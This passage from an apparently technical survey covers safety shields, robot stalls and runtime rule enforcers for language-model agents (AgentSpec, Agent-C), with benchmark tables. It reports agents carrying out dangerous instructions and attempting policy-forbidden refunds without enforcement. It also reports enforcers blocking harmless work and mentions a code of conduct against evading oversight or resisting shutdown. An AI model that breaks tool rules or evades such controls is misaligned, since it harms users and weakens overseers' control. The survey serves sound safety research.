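3. If it cannot, the first program weakens the guarantees too.
4. The second program computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

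In Minepump, the first test, a controller drains a mine. It must run the pump when the water is high and switch it off when there is methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. In deployment they sometimes do, and the two guarantees conflict. The repaired specification requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. The table gives the results in deployment, where success means obeying the repaired specification. CPO and PPO-Lag are learning methods that discourage violations during training but do not block actions.

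| Controller | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program for the original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed program for the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learner with a fixed shield for both original rules | −747 | 0% |
| Learner with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% |
| PPO-Lag | −691 | 1% |

Only the adaptive shield and the fixed program for the repaired rules succeeded, and the learner with the shield earned much more than the program. The learner could, for example, run the pump early when electricity was cheap.

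Georgescu and colleagues also added a progress goal, that high water must always eventually clear. No strategy can guarantee this if methane may stay forever, so they assumed that methane is absent for two steps in a row infinitely often. Progress then follows from the safety rules. If the water is high during such an interval, the rules force the pump to run for both steps, which the model assumes is enough to clear the water. As with the conveyor belt, the agent cannot stall. But the checker cannot detect a violation of the methane assumption. It can only warn the operators that no methane-free interval has occurred for a long time.

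In the second test, *Seaquest*, the rules do not force progress in this way. The specification requires that the submarine never run out of oxygen and that it eventually reach every diver who appears. The designers assume that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the evaluation it falls by two once the level reaches 48. Some divers are then too deep to reach safely, so the repair drops two of the rescue goals and keeps the oxygen rule.

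| Agent | Average reward | Share of runs that obey the oxygen rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | 0.0 | 0% |
| Fixed shield with the wrong oxygen model | 0.0 | 0% |
| Fixed shield with the right oxygen model from the start | 75.6 | 100% |
| Adaptive shield | 58.8 | 100% |
| CPO | 20.0 | 100% |
| PPO-Lag | 22.5 | 100% |

Given how widely the results varied over five training runs, the adaptive shield did about as well as one built with the right model from the start. But the 100% success rate covers only oxygen. Georgescu and colleagues left out the rescue goals because the shield cannot enforce them, so the rate does not show that the submarine reached any divers.

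### Shields built from data

Shielding research from 2026 has made the models easier to obtain, but safety and progress still differ. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends templates to games where both players move at the same time. It proves that the template for safety is maximally permissive, but for the goal of visiting a region infinitely often, it proves only that every strategy following the template wins.

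In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields for environments with unknown transition probabilities. They collect samples and compute, for each transition that matters for safety, a range that very likely contains the true probability. They design the shield for the worst case within those ranges. More samples narrow the ranges, so the shield blocks fewer actions.

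Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use specifications that allow a small risk of violation, which makes it harder to say which actions are safe. Suppose the limit is 1% and an agent passes two shortcuts, each with a 0.8% risk. It may take either one, but taking both would bring the total risk to about 1.6%. The shield therefore tracks the remaining risk. After the first shortcut about 0.2% is left, so the shield forbids the second. They prove that, under mild conditions, their shield allows exactly the policies that stay within the limit in the worst case. A most permissive shield for safety therefore exists even when the probabilities are uncertain. The result applies only to safety formulas.

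*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating the shield with data the agent gathers as it learns. The agent sometimes has to try actions the current shield forbids to collect that data, so the designers have to trade some safety for exploration.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves the progress requirement into training. Its learner estimates a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states, and searches for the minimum-cost policy that keeps this probability high enough. Designers can set the success rate they want across many runs, but no enforcer steps in when a particular run stalls.

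## Since 2018: agents that stay safe but stop progressing

A layer that enforces only safety lets an agent stall forever, but the theorems don't predict how often agents will stall, or why. Sometimes the layer causes the stall by blocking harmless actions or trapping the agent. In other cases, the agent would have failed anyway, or the task has no safe solution. Running the same agent without the layer and checking whether a safe route to the goal exists both help to tell these cases apart.

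### Frozen robots and hovering drones

Trautman and Krause described an early case in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). A robot crossing a dense crowd predicts where each pedestrian will go, finds that every path forward might lead to a collision, and stops. A safe path usually exists, because people would make room for the robot as they do for each other. Trautman and Krause argued that solving this "freezing robot" problem requires a model in which people react to the robot, and that better predictions of each person separately would not be enough. The robot stalls because its model of the environment leaves out those reactions.

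A safety layer can also stall a robot by being slow. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, describes an enforcer that keeps a small drone inside a virtual fence. In every control period, it checks the next command and replaces it if the drone could not stop in time afterwards. If no command is ready just before the deadline, a backup routine makes the drone hover. The enforcer used a general-purpose logic solver that had no guaranteed maximum running time, and in tests the drone hovered whenever the solver took too long.

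The drone stayed inside the fence, and it hovered less often once the checks ran faster, though de Niza and colleagues give no counts. The enforcement layer caused these pauses, and the pilot's commands may have been harmless. The paper's definition of a safe action allows the drone to hover forever, because it requires only that the drone remain in a state from which the enforcer can keep it inside the fence.

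### A filter that changes as little as possible

Many robots use a safety filter built on a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In a simple version, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −h.

So h can fall at a rate no greater than its current value. The limit is 2 per second when h is 2 and 0.1 per second when h is 0.1, and at the edge of the safe set, where h is 0, it cannot fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, provided the model of its motion is accurate. Among the commands that keep h within this limit, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's original command.

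Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, analysed a version that combines the filter with the controller. A second function V measures how far the robot is from its goal, and equals zero only there. At each moment the robot chooses the command u that minimises

‖u‖² + p w²

subject to

dV/dt ≤ −V + w (progress),
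dh/dt ≥ −h (safety).

The number w measures how far the robot falls short of the required progress, and p sets the penalty for that shortfall. If w were always zero, V would have to keep falling, much like the countdown in a liveness proof, and the robot would approach its goal. But in some positions no command could then meet both the safety and progress conditions, so the designers always enforce safety and allow the robot to fall short on progress.

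### Stuck behind an obstacle

In their simulation, the robot moves on a flat floor at whatever velocity u it chooses. The goal is at (0, 0), and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 has its centre at (0, 3). The two functions are

h = ½(x₁² + (x₂ − 3)²) − ½ × 1.5²,
V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²).

Suppose the robot is at (0, 4.5), touching the top of the obstacle, with the goal directly below on the far side. Here h = 0 and V = 10.125. If u₂ is the robot's upward velocity, the two conditions become

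4.5u₂ ≤ −10.125 + w,
1.5u₂ ≥ 0.

The safety condition forbids moving down. Moving up would increase both u and w. Moving sideways would increase the objective function without any immediate progress. The minimum is at u = 0 and w = 10.125, so the robot stops.

A small push does not free it. The table gives the value of V at several points on the obstacle's edge.

| Point on the edge | V | What a robot there does |
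|---|---|---|
| (0, 4.5), the top | 10.125 | stops, and returns after a small push |
| (1.37, 3.6) and (−1.37, 3.6) | 12.15 | stops, but a small push sends it up or down the edge |
| (0, 1.5), the bottom | 1.125 | leaves the obstacle and heads for the goal |

To get round the obstacle, a robot at the top must first pass a point where V is higher, but the controller moves the robot along the edge only in the direction that lowers V. Any robot that touches the edge between the two points at height 3.6 therefore slides up to the top and stays there. In the simulation, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the goal.

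The robot could go around the obstacle, because the floor on either side is clear. Without the safety condition, the same controller would reach the goal by driving through the obstacle. The robot stalls because the controller combines that condition with a measure of progress, V, that ignores the obstacle. V also counts sideways distance six times as heavily as vertical distance, so a detour registers as a large loss of progress. If that weight were below 3, a robot exactly at the top would still stop, but any sideways push would send it round to the goal.

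Reis and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for such a stall to be stable, based on how sharply V and h curve there. This condition is stricter than necessary. In this example, it holds for sideways motion but fails for vertical motion, yet the stall is still stable because the safety condition brings the robot back to the edge.

The safety condition cannot remove this stall because a robot that stays at (0, 4.5) forever never leaves the safe set. The theory of liveness explains this limit, but it does not make the stall inevitable, since a planner with a map would find the way round.

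Relaxing the progress requirement can cause a stall even without an obstacle. Suppose a robot on a straight track must reach x = 0, V is ½x², and a steady wind pushes the robot away from the goal at a speed of 1. The robot stops where x³ = 2/p, according to the general formula that Reis and colleagues derive for resting points away from an obstacle. With p = 5, it stops 0.74 from the goal. Raising p to 5,000 reduces that distance to about 0.07, so tuning p can remove most of the gap.

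### Removing the stall

A robot can stall at the edge of an obstacle only where V and h increase most steeply along the same line. Reis and colleagues propose letting the controller rotate V around the goal while the robot moves, and adding a third condition that keeps the two directions from lining up near the obstacle. This in effect treats the stall as another bad state to avoid, so a safety condition can rule it out.

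The modified controller is proven to keep the robot safe and to leave no resting points on the edge. In the simulation, robots starting from the same points as before all reached the goal. The proof does not rule out a robot stopping elsewhere or circling forever.

*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) finds every possible resting point for a broad class of systems and proposes another modified filter. Control engineers have also begun to draw on the computer science literature. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) cites both Lamport's 1977 paper and *Defining Liveness*.

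### Two robots in each other's way

Robots can also block each other. Suppose two robots start at opposite ends of a line and need to swap places. Each heads straight for its goal at a speed proportional to the distance left. A shared filter keeps their centres at least one metre apart and changes their velocities as little as possible. They drive towards each other until they are one metre apart, and then both stop. Neither reverses, because stopping is the smallest change that keeps them far enough apart.

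On an open floor, a slight sideways error breaks this deadlock. The position of one robot relative to the other behaves like a single robot driving around a circular obstacle, with a progress measure that weights all directions equally, so the error grows until the robots slide past each other.

Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor have no room to get around each other. If the corridor has no passing place, no controller could get them past each other, and the task itself causes the deadlock. If it has one, a safe solution exists, but one robot has to back into the passing place, which takes it further from its goal. The filter does not make it back up, so the designers need a planner or a rule about which robot gives way.

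### Rules for language-model agents

Large language models now work as agents by calling tools, which are functions that look up an order, run code or send money. Each call goes through ordinary software before it takes effect, so an enforcer can check it there.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a language for such checks. Each rule specifies an event, the conditions to check when it happens, and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money to somebody outside the family, the enforcer asks the user for confirmation. Rule writers can choose from four responses:

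- stop the agent;
- ask the user whether to go ahead;
- carry out an action that the rule specifies;
- tell the model that it has broken a rule and let it plan something else.

Most of these responses have counterparts in the earlier theory. Schneider's monitors also stop the system, and carrying out a specified action resembles an edit automaton's insertion. Letting the model plan again corresponds to Schneider's milder response, in which the system chooses its own replacement step. Asking the user makes progress depend on someone the enforcer cannot control, so the agent waits if nobody answers.

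The conditions in an AgentSpec rule refer only to the run so far, so a rule that blocks an action enforces a safety property. This includes rules that apply when the agent tries to finish. For example, an agent can obey "never finish while a file is open" by working forever without closing the file.

### What the rules cost

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that controls a robotic arm. Without them, the agent carried out many dangerous instructions, including 78.57% of those likely to break something. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten hazard categories. The rules also lowered the agent's completion rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%.

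So the layer accounts for a net loss of about 4 percentage points. The agent already failed at 41% of the safe tasks without any rules, which is a problem with the agent or the tasks. The 4-point loss does not follow from the theorems, because an enforcer with accurate rules can ban dangerous actions without affecting safe ones. One of the rules allows the agent to pour water only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. If the designers forget to list a sink, the agent cannot empty a mug into it.

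The tests on a code-writing agent give a rough idea of how often rules flag harmless code. Across 25 categories of risky instruction, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs themselves and allowed 58 of them, about one in six, because the code could do no harm. In one category, all 24 flagged programs were harmless. An enforcer that stopped the agent whenever a rule flagged a program would have blocked all 58, whereas one that asked a person let them through.

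In the tests on a self-driving system, the rules also helped a car that had stopped behind a stationary obstacle in the fast lane and failed to change lanes and reach its destination. With rules that adjust the planner's settings, every run of this scenario complied with the traffic law. The rules could help because the car could already change lanes and needed only different settings.

### Rules about the order of tool calls

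*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls. Its language has five basic kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Example | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Forall | the agent never deletes the folder "/root" | safety |
| Before | the agent opens a file before reading it | safety |
| After | whenever the agent opens a file, it later closes it | liveness |
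| Exists | the agent creates resource 456 at some point | liveness |
| Seq | the agent uses resource 123 and later disposes of it | liveness |

Before each call, Agent-C adds the call to the session record and uses a logic solver to check whether some continuation could satisfy all the rules. It allows the call only if one could. This is the closure test from 1985, applied to sessions that eventually end.

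Testing all the rules together also catches conflicts like the one in the earlier locked-session example. If one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens and another bans closing files, Agent-C prevents it from opening any.

"Before" rules work well with this test. In the retail example, the agent may look up an order only if it has already confirmed the customer's identity and the order belongs to that customer. If the model skips the identity check, Agent-C blocks the lookup.

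The method is limited for After rules, such as one that requires the agent to close a file after opening it. Once the file is open, the agent could always close it later, so the solver keeps finding that the rule can still be satisfied. Only when the model tries to end the session does Agent-C return an error in place of the final reply, and the file is still open. An edit automaton would have held back the "open" until the agent issued the "close", which cannot work if the agent needs to read the file before closing it. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends without such an error obeys the rules, but they do not prove that a session will end without one.

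### Retrying after a block

When Agent-C blocks a call, it has the model try again. If the operators run the model themselves, Agent-C can discard only the faulty part of the call and have the model generate a different continuation. If a company hosts the model, Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again.

Agent-C limits the number of attempts, so the model cannot retry one call forever. When the model reaches the limit, Agent-C records an error message, and the model receives it before choosing its next action. This is a form of bounded liveness, but it guarantees only that the attempts end, either with a permitted call or with an error. Agent-C's formal rules do not limit the number of errors in a session, so a model could keep proposing forbidden calls and never finish.

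How the model retries affects how much it gets done. The small model Qwen3-8B succeeded on 42.1% of retail tasks when it could correct part of a call, compared with 36.5% when it had to start again. On airline tasks the figures were 39.3% and 36.7%. The rules were the same and the agent obeyed them every time, so the difference comes from the recovery method.

### Did the agents finish their tasks?

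Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks that simulate customer service, with another language model playing the customer. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge each call against a written policy. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent obeyed all the rules, and the percentage in which it obeyed them and finished the task.

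| Model | Layer | Retail: obeyed | Retail: obeyed and finished | Airline: obeyed | Airline: obeyed and finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
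| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |

Agent-C seems to help agents finish their tasks, but some of the apparent gain comes from the scoring, which counts a task as finished only if the agent also obeyed the rules. Without an enforcement layer, Qwen3-32B obeyed the rules in 37.7% of retail tasks, so it could not have scored higher than that. It may have finished many other tasks while breaking the rules. Counting those, its completion rate could be anywhere from 25.5% to 87.8%.

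For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on retail tasks, the same calculation gives a range of 76.5% to 83.5%. Its score with Agent-C was 80.5%, so the layer's effect on completion is between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 4. On airline tasks the range is 42% to 72%, which is too wide to show whether the layer reduced completion much.

The DynaGuard result on retail tasks is easier to interpret because the model and tasks stayed the same. Adding the layer cut the share of tasks that the agent finished within the rules from 25.5% to 9.6%, and the agent still broke the rules in 23% of tasks. An inaccurate judge can therefore block useful work and still miss violations.

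With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed every rule on the airline tasks but failed to finish 56% of them. It failed at least 28% without Agent-C, so much of the failure comes from the model or the difficulty of the tasks. The published scores do not show what caused the rest.

### When stopping is the right result

Designers sometimes want an agent to leave a task unfinished. In one τ-bench task, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account, which the shop's policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund when it ran without an enforcement layer, but with Agent-C it refused and passed the case to a human.

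Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer's goal was forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the harmful goal in five of them without an enforcement layer and in none with Agent-C. Counting only finished tasks would make this improvement look like a loss.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct would require its AI models to abandon a task if someone shut them down partway through. Its main aim is to keep humans in meaningful control of AI, and it forbids models to try to evade human oversight (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). It also bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

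The draft is meant to guide training, not to enforce rules at runtime, but in such a case it puts human control ahead of progress, much as the robot filter puts safety ahead of progress. This works only if stopping is safe. A customer-service agent can usually drop a refund without harm, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger. An unfinished task also doesn't show whether a model stopped because it had no permitted way to continue or because it gave up too early. To tell which happened, evaluators need tasks that they know an agent can finish within the rules.
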